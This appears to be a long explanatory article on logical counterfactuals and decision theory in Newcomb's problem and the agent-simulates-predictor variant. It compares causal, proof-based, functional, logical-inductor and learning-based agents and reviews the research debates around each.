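Causal decision theory gives the same answer without the calculation. One can formalize it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to the value being considered, and works out the effects. The prediction is not an effect of the action, so it stays the same, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not the agent knows the prediction. This agrees with Schwarz's verdict on the glass box.

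However, the rule also treats things as independent when they cannot differ. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs, with the same payoffs as in Critch's example. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p+1. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. The calculation gives weight to impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the rule likewise considers A=2 together with Ω=1, even though the predictor calls the agent's own program.

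A milder version holds fixed only what the agent has calculated. In the ordinary problem, the agent cannot calculate the prediction without first calculating its own choice, so it can still take one box. In ASP, it can calculate the prediction before choosing, so it takes both. But an agent with this rule may want to avoid the calculation. It could gain up to $999,000 by arranging never to learn the prediction, provided the predictor could tell that it would then take one box.

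A causal decision theorist also has a reason to abandon the theory in advance. Before the predictor reads its code, a causal agent would rewrite itself as "return 1", because this causes the predictor to fill the box. It sees no such benefit if the predictor already has the old code and is working out what the agent will rewrite itself as. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with "retro blackmail". A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself to refuse after the researcher has copied its code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal agent doesn't do so, because it regards the copy's behaviour as independent of its own, and the researcher foresees this and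 blackmails it.

### Following what can be proved

Reading the "if" as provable implication lets the prediction vary with the choice when the agent can prove that the two are connected. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst, like LaVictoire's agents, but it chooses among policies. For each outcome, it looks for a policy that provably implies that outcome, and it returns the first one it finds. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy on its list.

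In retro blackmail, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm starts with 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the researcher's copy of the algorithm would also refuse, so the researcher never releases the virus. The algorithm therefore refuses to pay. Nobody has to tell it where its copies are, because proving what the outcome will be requires locating them. The algorithm needs a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want to define the best policy and don't expect anyone to run the algorithm.

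They also warn that PA may be too weak to supply the right proofs if other agents are searching for proofs about what the algorithm will do. This happens in ASP, where PA proves Ω=2 but not Ω=A, so the agent takes both boxes.

Part of the problem is that the statement is an implication. An implication is true whenever its consequent is true, so a proof of Ω=2 also gives proofs of "if A=1 then Ω=2" and "if A=2 then Ω=2". An agent that relies on provable implications therefore holds a calculated prediction fixed, as the causal rule does. The two rules differ only when the agent can prove how the prediction depends on its choice without proving what the prediction is, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

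Stronger axioms do not give a better answer. The predictor's system, ZFC, proves A=2, so it also proves every statement of the form "A=1 would yield $X", including those for $0 and $1,000,000. PA proves only one of these statements.

The same thing happens when the algorithm evaluates a simpler program from outside. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and hence that Med would yield 3. The algorithm may therefore name Med as the program's best policy. In ASP, it would recommend that the program "return 1" take both boxes, because PA proves that the program does not return 2 and hence that A=2 would yield $1,001,000. Proof-based agents avoid this error about themselves by making their own choice unprovable. This protects their search but does not explain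 what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that it always makes sense to ask this. They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

### Intervening on the decision function

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output, rather than which physical act, would lead to the best outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, sums up the rule in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". Functional decision theory generalizes Dai's updateless decision theory.

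The central notion is subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on the same function if both compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288+1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too. They say that Newcomb's predictor contains an accurate representation of the agent's decision function rather than literally running it, so the agent has a kind of twin inside the predictor.

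Soares and Fallenstein's graph-based proposal for UDT turns this into a procedure:

1. Draw a graph of the world that includes logical as well as causal connections, with one node for the agent's algorithm.
2. For each policy, set that node to the policy and carry the change along the arrows.
3. Return the policy with the highest expected payoff.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the node, F, to the agent's choice A and another to the prediction Ω. Setting F to 1 gives A=1, Ω=1 and $1,000,000. Setting it to 2 gives A=2, Ω=2 and $1,000. With the same graph for ASP, the agent also takes one box. It does so even after calculating Ω=2, provided it ignores that value and works out Ω afresh for each setting of F.

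Whether ASP has the same graph depends on whether the predictor contains the agent's function. Drescher's predictor never runs the agent's decision procedure, but Yudkowsky and Soares define representation broadly enough to include a mental model or notes on scratch paper. They also write that an FDT agent does not imagine any difference between its action and "a sufficiently competent prediction" of it. A predictor that proves its answer from sound axioms is as competent as a predictor can be, which is a reason to draw the arrow from F to Ω.

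The definition in terms of a shared function suggests the opposite. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise describes subjunctive dependence as holding between implementations of the same function. But the ASP predictor implements a search through proofs, which is a different function from F. Similarly, someone can see from the last digits, 8 and 8, that 6288+1048 must be even without computing the sum, and no working calculator will contradict them. If the sum had been 7337, the last digits would still have been 8 and 8, so the person would presumably still have answered "even". This suggests that their answer does not depend on the sum. One could reply that 8+8 would then have been odd as well. The calculator analogy cannot settle this, because it does not establish how far a change in one piece of arithmetic spreads to others.

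The same uncertainty affects the intervention. If setting F to 1 changes the function's output but not the agent's source code, the predictor reads the same code as before and finds the same proof of A=2, so the large box is empty and taking one box yields $0. To get Ω=1 by ordinary reasoning, one would have to change the code as well, for example to "return 1". But Yudkowsky and Soares's agent considers what would happen if this very process reached a different conclusion, and they explicitly reject the question of what would happen if the agent used a different process. Whether the code changes too hardly matters when the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy's output changes with the agent's, but it determines the prediction when the predictor reasons from the code.

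*Embedded Agency* points out that it is easy to compare different programs from outside, because whoever describes the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can substitute one program for another. An agent inside the world is not given this separation. So although "return 1" would get the million, a different program cannot infer from this what would happen if it took one box itself.

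Someone still has to decide where the graph needs an arrow from the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask how UDT could recognize a copy of itself that was written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Finding every exact copy would still not be enough. They describe a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With an arrow from the agent's algorithm to this opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8×2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8×1 + 0.2×3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. Without the arrow, defecting is always worth 1 more. They raise the same question about other agents that act on an imperfect model of this one, and conclude that no satisfactory way of building such graphs exists.

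*Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that this control drops off sharply as the logical correlation weakens, but adds that nobody knows how this would work. A measure of correlation based on accuracy alone would treat the ASP predictor like a perfect copy, since it is always right, while one based on similarity of code might give the predictor almost no weight. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full specification of FDT needs both a theory of counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents and a notion of similarity.

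One attempt to do without such a theory is *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which counts two algorithms as equivalent only if someone can build the equivalence. The agent starts from the action that causal decision theory recommends and then looks for equivalences that are likely to hold. In ASP, the agent would search for a usable correspondence between its own program and the predictor's very different one, instead of asking whether the predictor "contains" it. If the search failed, the agent would take both boxes, its default.

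### Taking the expected payoff given each choice

An agent that uses probabilities can estimate its payoff given A=1 without proving anything about Ω. It can be uncertain about the outputs of programs whose code it knows, because it has not finished the calculation. If it thinks the predictor is probably right, it will expect Ω=1 given A=1 and Ω=2 given A=2, and take one box.

This stops working once the agent has calculated Ω=2, because the prediction then has probability 1 whichever action the agent assumes. If the agent is also certain of its own choice, A=1 has probability 0 and the expectation conditional on it is undefined.

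Adding a little randomness makes the expectation defined again, but the expectation can still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes the best action only if a cosmic ray hits its hardware. Given that it takes this action, the agent should expect to be damaged and to pay for a reset, so the action looks bad because of what would have caused it.

Accidents mislead the agent in ASP whether it normally takes one box or both, because the predictor does not foresee them. If the agent normally takes both, the predictor leaves the large box empty, and accidentally taking one yields nothing. If it normally takes one, the large box is full, and accidentally taking both yields $1,001,000. Taking both looks $1,000 better either way. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* derives this for a predictor whose beliefs are one step behind the agent's. The large box holds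 $1,000,000 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking one box. If the agent takes one box except in rare random trials, and the predictor assigns this a probability of 0.99, the agent expects $990,000 from one box and $991,000 from both. It switches to both, the predictor learns to expect this, and the large box ends up almost empty. The post's remedy takes some of the estimates from an earlier state of belief, but its author later added that the article has major flaws.

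In 2016, Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm for ASP that compares conditional expectations and chooses early enough for the predictor to simulate the choice. It relies on a "logical uncertainty engine", a component that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The agent cannot prove that the predictor's stronger axioms are consistent, but the engine can assign their consistency a high probability. The agent can then expect the prediction to match its choice without proving that it does. A proof-based agent cannot do this because it cannot use a claim that is merely probable.

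A reader doubted that the algorithm always takes one box, even if it considers the predictor's axioms probably consistent. The agent might treat its own choice as evidence about them. In the discussion, the argument took roughly this form:

1. Suppose that I take both boxes. Either I have made a mistake, or the predictor's axioms are inconsistent.
2. I trust my own reasoning, so a mistake is much less likely.
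3. An inconsistent system proves everything, including A=1, so a predictor that uses one fills the large box whatever I do.
4. Taking both boxes therefore yields almost certainly $1,001,000, while one box can never yield more than $1,000,000.

This requires a predictor that fills the box if its axioms are inconsistent, for example one that looks only for a proof of A=1. It also requires the agent to be very confident that it won't take both boxes by mistake. Let i be the probability that the axioms are inconsistent and the agent takes both boxes, and s the probability that they are consistent and it takes both by mistake. Given A=2, the large box is full with probability i/(i+s). Taking both looks better than a certain $1,000,000 if this probability exceeds 0.999, so i must be more than 999 times s.

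Suppose that i is one in a million. If s is one in ten million, the agent expects about $910,000 from taking both boxes, so it takes one. If s is one in ten billion, it expects about $1,000,900 from taking both, so it takes both. The agent therefore makes a worse choice when it trusts itself more. If the axioms are consistent and the predictor foresees that the agent will take both boxes, the large box is empty, and the agent was also wrong to consider such a mistake so unlikely.

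Mennen replied that there was no proof that the algorithm behaves correctly. The paper had mentioned that it might not, but Mennen now considered this problem more serious. The algorithm seemed to behave reasonably only if the agent did not trust itself too much. That lack of trust would have terrible consequences for an agent making a series of decisions, because it has to plan on the assumption that its later choices will be sensible. Mennen wanted to replace the conditional expectation with something "of a more counterfactual nature" but could not say coherently what that would mean.

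Choosing early also causes trouble if the agent has to report the result of a full simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. Mennen suggested that the agent could divide its output into parts, choose the boxes early, and leave the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about. The agent would need a way to decide which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each. Mennen intended the algorithm as a minimal solution and did not claim it was fully general.

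### Assuming the link or deriving it

Two of the four answers start from an assumption about whether the prediction varies with the choice. Holding the prediction fixed assumes that it does not, and FDT's graph links the two only if whoever draws it adds an arrow. The other two answers try to derive the link. Provable implication starts from the agent's axioms, which are too weak for this in ASP. Conditional expectation uses the agent's probabilities, so the agent must already judge that the predictor's axioms are probably consistent, and the link is lost once the agent has calculated the prediction.

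| Rule for supposing A=1 | What it implies if the agent has calculated Ω=2 | Choice in ASP | Main difficulty | Link between choice and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the prediction fixed | Ω=2 | both boxes | allows impossible cases, such as identical programs that act differently | assumed absent |
| Provable implication | Ω=2 | both boxes | cannot express that a proven prediction would have been different | derived from axioms, if they are strong enough |
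| Intervene on the decision function | Ω=1 with an arrow to the prediction, Ω=2 without | one box with the arrow, both without | no general method for drawing the arrows | assumed in the graph |
| Conditional expectation | Ω=2, though Ω=1 may have been likely before the calculation | both boxes after the calculation, possibly one before | treats the choice as evidence about accidents or faulty axioms | derived from probabilities |

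## Do agents that learn probabilities do better than agents that search for proofs?

Mennen's algorithm relies on a component that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that does this, called a logical inductor, and proves what it learns in the long run. An agent that uses a logical inductor can come to trust a predictor whose axioms the agent could never prove consistent. The agent still loses the million if it waits to learn the prediction before deciding.

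### A market in mathematical statements

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a logical inductor as a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Traders can buy or sell shares at the current price, which is the probability that the inductor assigns to the statement that day. For example, if a share in "program A returns 1" costs 50 cents, the inductor assigns that statement a probability of 50%. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and publishes more proven statements every day. The market counts as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

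Suppose that an endless series of slow programs all return 1, but the market never charges more than 90 cents for a share that pays $1 if a given program returns 1. A trader could buy one share, wait until the theorem prover proves that the program returns 1, collect $1 and buy the next. It would earn at least 10 cents each time, so its total profit would grow without limit. No trader can make unlimited profit this way against a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices for later programs must rise towards $1, often long before it has the resources to run them.

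An agent can base its decisions on these prices. On day n, it calculates its expected payoff given A=1 and given A=2, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. But these expectations can be wrong in much the same way as a spurious proof. Scott Garrabrant (2017) shows this in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* for the choice between $5 and $10. A trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the $10, and the bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The resulting price makes the $10 look bad, so the agent takes the $5. The trader therefore loses nothing and can repeat the bet in the next round.

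The usual remedy is to make the agent explore, which means that in a small share of rounds it picks an action by a pseudorandom rule that the inductor cannot predict. The trader then loses money whenever the agent explores and takes the $10, and the agent eventually learns to take the $10 in ordinary rounds too. Exploration plays the same role as the chicken rule in a proof-based agent.

### Why this agent takes both boxes

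In a version of ASP for such an agent, the agent runs the market to day n, and the predictor runs it only to a much earlier day, g(n). The predictor puts $1,000,000 times its probability that A=1 in the large box. By day n, the agent can calculate this probability, so it knows the amount X in the box. It expects X from taking only the large box and X+$1,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

Exploration doesn't correct this, because the predictor can't foresee exploratory choices. As with accidental choices, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whichever choice the agent usually makes.

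Garrabrant found this result for a predictor with exactly the same beliefs as the agent. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10, but it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5. Taking the $10 always looks $5 better, so the agent learns to take it and loses the large reward.

A much stronger predictor would not cause this problem. It could foresee the agent's exploration, so it would fill the large box when the agent explores by taking one box and leave it empty when the agent explores by taking both. The agent would then learn that taking one box pays more. Like proof-based agents, the learning agent does well against a predictor stronger than itself and badly against a weaker one.

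*Predictable Exploration*, a forum post from October 2017, attributes the trouble to what an agent learns by exploring. The agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but its payoff in Newcomb's problem depends on what it predictably does. The post proposes exploring in a way that others can predict, using an earlier state of the market.

A logical inductor's earlier state could also stand in for the prior in updateless decision theory. An updateless agent uses the probabilities it had before it learned anything, but Garrabrant notes that a logical inductor has no such prior. It does have the probabilities it assigned on earlier days, before it had worked out the prediction.

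### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turns this into a procedure with two stages. To decide on day n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the market to an early day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski suggests the logarithm of n.
2. It considers a list of policies. Each is a program that takes the market prices of day n as input and returns an action. One policy might be "take one box", and another "take both boxes if the large box is probably full".
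3. It uses the prices of day f(n) to estimate the payoff given each policy and selects the policy with the highest estimate. In a few rounds, it explores by selecting a policy pseudorandomly.
4. It runs the market to day n, gives the prices to the selected policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

The early market may not yet trade in statements about a number as large as n. With f(n)=log₂ n, rounded down, problems 1,048,576 through 2,097,151 all use the market from day 20. The agent therefore estimates each policy's payoff for an unspecified problem in this range. The policy can take the details of the actual problem into account later.

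The list of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too quickly, most of the estimates will be poor, and the market will often have overrated the policy with the highest estimate. But if the list grows slowly enough, a trader can find all the policies near the top and bet that they are overrated. The trader's profits then push the estimates down.

Suppose the agent faces ASP on day 1,048,576 with f(n)=log₂ n, and the predictor can run the market to day √n, which is day 1,024. The predictor fills the large box if it gives A=1 a probability of at least 95%. The decision then goes as follows:

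1. On day 20, the market estimates about $1,000,000 for "take one box" and $1,000 for "take both boxes". It has learned this from smaller problems in which the agent explored. The day-f(n) market could not foresee the exploration, but the predictor ran for longer and could work out which policy the agent had selected. It filled the box if that policy was to take one box and left it empty if the policy was to take both.
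2. The agent selects "take one box".
3. The predictor repeats the first 20 days of the calculation, sees which policy the agent has selected, and fills the large box.
4. On day 1,048,576, the agent's prices show that the box is full. The policy takes one box anyway, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

The numbers only illustrate the order of events. The method's guarantees concern what happens as n grows without limit, so a market that has run for 20 days may well assign absurd probabilities.

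With this cutoff, the agent can do slightly better still by taking one box with probability 96%. The predictor still fills the box, and the agent's average payoff is $1,000,040. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the probability the predictor assigns to one-boxing, the best policy is to take one box every time.

### Why the early stage can trust the predictor

Demski expected that a proof-based agent could not decide so early, because by the time it could verify the predictor, it would have run too long to be predicted. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger formal system, within limits, from that system's track record, so it doesn't need to verify the predictor's axioms.

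For example, a trader could buy shares in "this program returns 1" whenever ZFC has a short proof of it. The market's own theorem prover might use only PA, but the market can still settle each statement later by running the program. If ZFC's proofs keep giving the right answer, the trader keeps making money until the prices follow ZFC's theorems. The market never needs a proof that ZFC is consistent.

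In Demski's version of ASP, the predictor therefore no longer has the stronger axioms that gave it an advantage in the proof-based models, and the agent and predictor differ only in how long they run. The agent can calculate everything the predictor believes, and it gets the million only because it chooses its policy before doing that calculation.

### How early should the first stage be?

If f(n) is too small, the agent chooses its policy using beliefs that are still chaotic. If f(n) is larger than g(n), the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses its policy, so a policy of taking both boxes looks $1,000 better than a policy of taking one. The table compares three choices of f(n) for a predictor that runs to day √n. The third column assumes that the market needs 1,000 days to reach sensible beliefs.

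| f(n) | Early stage when n=1,048,576 | Smallest n with sensible beliefs | Does the agent select its policy before it can know the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | day 20 | 2^1000 | yes, for large n |
| fourth root of n | day 32 | 10^12 | yes |
| n^(3/4) | day 32,768 | 10,000 | no |

With a slower f(n), the agent can handle weaker predictors but takes far longer to reach sensible decisions. No single f(n) works for every predictor, because there could always be one that stops even earlier.

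The same choice arises in the counterfactual mugging if a calculation, such as whether some distant digit of π is even, replaces the coin. The agent pays if the calculation is too hard for the market on day f(n). Making it also pay when the calculation is easier requires a smaller f(n), and Demski says one then has to "accept crazier possibilities".

He calls the method a "dirty trick" that provides no insight, because someone has to choose f(n) carefully and he has no principle for doing so. But he considers it "a dirty hack that cleanly solves more problems at once" than any other he knows. He concludes from it that logical counterfactuals have no uniquely correct answer. Each early stage gives its own answer to what would happen if the agent chose differently, though some stages give more sensible answers than others.

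The method also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever f(n) is, as long as it keeps growing. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, in which case the agent gets 0. Demski's sketch of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that by day f(n) there is a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. The agent then selects a policy that doesn't cross, so it crosses only if it is exploring.
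3. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so crossing does yield 0.
4. A proof that crossing yields 0 would therefore make this true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields 0.

The agent then never crosses except when it explores, and the explosions seem to confirm its belief. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment. If the argument is correct, replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulties that Löb's theorem causes, because the inductor still believes whatever its theorem prover proves.

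Christiano also thought policy selection looked very close to Dai's UDT2, in which an agent repeatedly considers whether to become another program. Demski knew of no problem that policy selection solves but UDT2 would be expected to fail on, though he pointed out that he could define his own method precisely. Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the very beginning and decide immediately. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise them.

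Years later, the researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage. A market that has run to day f(f(n)) would decide how to use the market of day f(n), which would decide how to use the market of day n. Demski preferred to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore when it chooses a policy. An agent may give up control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

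Martín Soto replied to Ngo that more stages protect the agent against learning too much too early, but also give more power to a very early market that makes silly decisions. One still has to decide how fast f(n) should grow. He considers the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable". An early market is chaotic because it has not yet learned enough, but a later one may have learned too much, including the prediction. To stop in the right place, an agent would have to know in advance which information to take into account. Unless it was lucky enough to start with the right beliefs, it could find this out only by thinking for a long time, and by then it would have learned the information it was trying to avoid.

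Soto's argument rules out a method that works for every problem, but some f(n) may still work well for the problems an agent is likely to meet. In ASP, someone who knows roughly how strong the predictor is can choose an f(n) below g(n).

### Trying out other agents in the same problem

Asymptotic Decision Theory (ADT) gets the million by comparing the payoffs that different programs would get in the agent's place. It uses an "embedder", a function that takes any agent and returns the payoff that agent would get in the problem. For ASP, the embedder gives the agent's program to the predictor, fills the large box accordingly, lets the agent choose, and returns the payoff. This is $1,000,000 for the program "return 1" and $1,000 for "return 2". The agent then imitates the program that does best.

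*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) includes ASP and the lack of any need for exploration among the successes of asymptotic decision theory (ADT). Success in ASP is unsurprising if the agent is given the right embedder, but an agent inside the world has to find that embedder itself. ADT therefore uses a second algorithm to choose among candidate embedders. This algorithm keeps those that match reality when the agent itself is the input, then acts on the one that predicts the highest utility.

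*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that this is the wrong test, and illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and crash unless at least one swerves. Suppose that both drivers use ADT. An embedder might give the correct payoff for an ADT agent, but give a program that always drives straight on the payoff it would get if the other driver recognised it and swerved. This embedder passes the test, because the test uses only the ADT agent as input. Both drivers might then imitate the program that always drives straight on, and crash.

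The post proposes correcting ADT by testing each embedder with the policy that the agent will finally select. That would exclude the misleading embedder, because the payoff it assigns to its best policy is higher than the driver can really get. But according to the post, the corrected theory would probably behave much like the logical inductor agent that conditions on its actions, and that agent takes both boxes in ASP. ADT may therefore succeed in ASP because of the same feature that makes it fail in games.

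ADT also needs a finite set of embedders. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives the example of a button that delivers an electric shock every time it is pressed. An infinite set could include, for every number n, an embedder on which the button delivers n shocks and then rewards forever. After any number of shocks, there is still an embedder on which the next press gives a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

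### Repeated play

The agents so far try to get the best payoff in the current round, even when they learn from earlier ones. An agent that also cares about later rounds has another reason to take one box if its choice now affects the next prediction. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical learning theory for AI alignment, discussed this case with Demski. She claims that the result depends on where the predictor gets its information:

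- If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent converges to taking one box. The predictor is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent learns that taking one box for long enough leads the predictor to fill the large box.
- If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent converges to taking both boxes, because no choice it makes has any effect on the prediction.

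Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the large box in the next round. Taking one box is therefore worth it unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent now.

Demski asked about an agent that cares this little about the future. Kosoy answered that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. She was more interested in agents that start out ignorant and need time to learn, and taking that time only makes sense if they care about the distant future.

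Demski didn't think the agent's preferences were the whole explanation. If the agent and the predictor can both think for a while before the first round, the predictor may get that round right, and an agent that predictably takes one box would then earn more in it. The same difficulty arises in the last round, where the agent has no later rounds to protect and so takes both boxes, as even a weak predictor can predict. If everyone knows which round is the last, the reason to take one box in the round before it also disappears, and so on back to the first round.

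Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. An agent with much more computing power could make the predictor wrong by calculating the prediction and doing the opposite. Demski replied that the agent has no reason to do this. The agent could also learn about the predictor before meeting it, by spending the first part of its thinking time on smaller, similar problems. There it might notice that it gets better results by deciding early when someone is trying to predict it.

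A theorem about reinforcement learning is consistent with Kosoy's claim about predictors that ignore the agent's choices. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn a value for each action and favour the action with the highest value. They prove that such an agent can converge to a policy only if every action it takes is optimal given that policy. "Take one box" fails this condition if the predictor reads the policy, because the large box is then full and taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more.

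### Learning not to calculate too much

Kosoy also described a version of ASP in which the agent learns to stay predictable. Her agent can use a computer to run any program for a limited time. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's source code and current state, and tries to simulate what the agent will do. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to run too. If the simulation fails, the predictor might, for example, leave the large box empty.

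The agent can learn from experience that if it runs no expensive programs and takes one box, the large box will be full. This rule describes only part of the agent's world, but following it guarantees $1,000,000. If there is no way to exploit the predictor, no other rule guarantees more, so Kosoy expects the agent to converge to following this one.

The result is the same if the agent also learns exactly how the prediction depends on its own state. It can't work out from this what its state will be, so it is guaranteed only the $1,000 for taking both boxes.

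Slepnev's limited predictor problem is similar in that the agent must finish within N steps. His agent had to prove in time that it would finish, while Kosoy's can find the limit by trial and error over many rounds. Her agent also doesn't need anyone to choose f(n) for it, because calculating too much lowers its payoffs. But this works only if the agent plays often enough to learn the rule. Kosoy called the general idea behind this agent half-baked, and her argument is a sketch without a proof.

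### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves what certain learners converge to. The agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a payoff. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must either follow it or have good evidence against it, which the agent can get only by repeatedly testing the hypothesis's recommendations. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed its actual payoffs on average in the long run.

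One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the actual payoff. A hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it receives loses money until it can no longer outbid the others. All hypotheses get a small allowance from time to time, so even failed ones get further chances.

One of their theorems is directly relevant to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that in every round some option yields a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and that the agent's hypotheses can identify this option and calculate L. L may differ from round to round. Then the agent's average reward in the long run is at least the average of L.

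Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent's average payoff must therefore reach $1,000,000 in the long run. Taking both boxes pays only $1,000, so the share of rounds in which the agent does this must tend to zero.

In ASP, the same theorem leads to the opposite choice. Suppose the prediction is easy enough for the agent's hypotheses to calculate, and let X again be the amount in the large box. Taking both boxes always pays X+$1,000, which a hypothesis can calculate in advance, so the agent's average payoff must reach the average of X+$1,000. Taking only the large box pays X, so the agent has to take both boxes in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A predictor that learns this will leave the large box empty, and the agent will usually get $1,000.

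These results are consistent because they cannot both apply to the same predictor. If the hypotheses can calculate the prediction, the predictor cannot always be right about this agent. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and it will sometimes do so when the large box is empty. It then receives nothing, which is evidence against taking one box.

The theory concerns only the payoff in the current round, so the agent gives no weight to the effect of its choice on later predictions. Kosoy's learner, by contrast, takes one box for the sake of future rounds. Two agents that follow the theory can still learn to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem behind this is that for every outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, some pair of such agents converges to an outcome arbitrarily close to it.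 It doesn't guarantee that all pairs will cooperate.

### A policy that the predictor can read

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that chooses among policies in Newcomb's problem and takes one box. The program is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of possible worlds without assigning probabilities to them. It estimates each policy's lowest payoff across these worlds and selects the policy with the highest estimate.

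In one version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1 and the large box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability of taking only the large box, and the predictor reads this policy and predicts the agent's choice with a given accuracy. Taking only the large box is better if the accuracy is above 55%. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking only the large box when the accuracy was above this threshold and both boxes when it was below.

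The agent succeeds because it compares policies and accounts for how the prediction depends on the policy. But Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It also never calculates the prediction before it selects a policy. In ASP, the agent would have to work out for itself that the prediction depends on its policy, and select a policy before calculating the prediction.

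## Is the problem coherent, and is taking both boxes a mistake?

In ASP, a weak predictor is always right about an agent that could calculate the prediction and then do the opposite. Some readers doubt this is possible. Others accept it but think the problem is rigged, or that taking both boxes is not a mistake.

### Can a weak predictor be right about a stronger agent?

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any other difference between the options. He called such a person "contrapredictive". Suppose this chooser knows all the information the predictor has, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. The argument is short:

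1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take a certain option, and that this is true.
2. The chooser can draw the same conclusion, and so knows what the prediction is.
3. The chooser therefore takes a different option, which contradicts step 1.

The information must then imply either a false prediction or none. If all the information is true, it implies no prediction. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work it out without hearing it. Scriven thought this left determinism intact, since one could still explain the choice afterwards. He also noted that a computer could be the chooser, because the motive is simple to program.

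Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument has a hidden premise, which is that both parties can finish their calculations. But how much the predictor has to calculate depends on how much the chooser calculates, and vice versa. Suppose each has to simulate the other step by step and needs one step more than the other has. If the chooser has 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, and then the chooser needs 1,002. For any fixed chooser there is a predictor that can finish, and for any fixed predictor there is a chooser that can finish, but there is no pair in which both can. Whoever has enough steps wins, and a predictor that can't finish has to guess.

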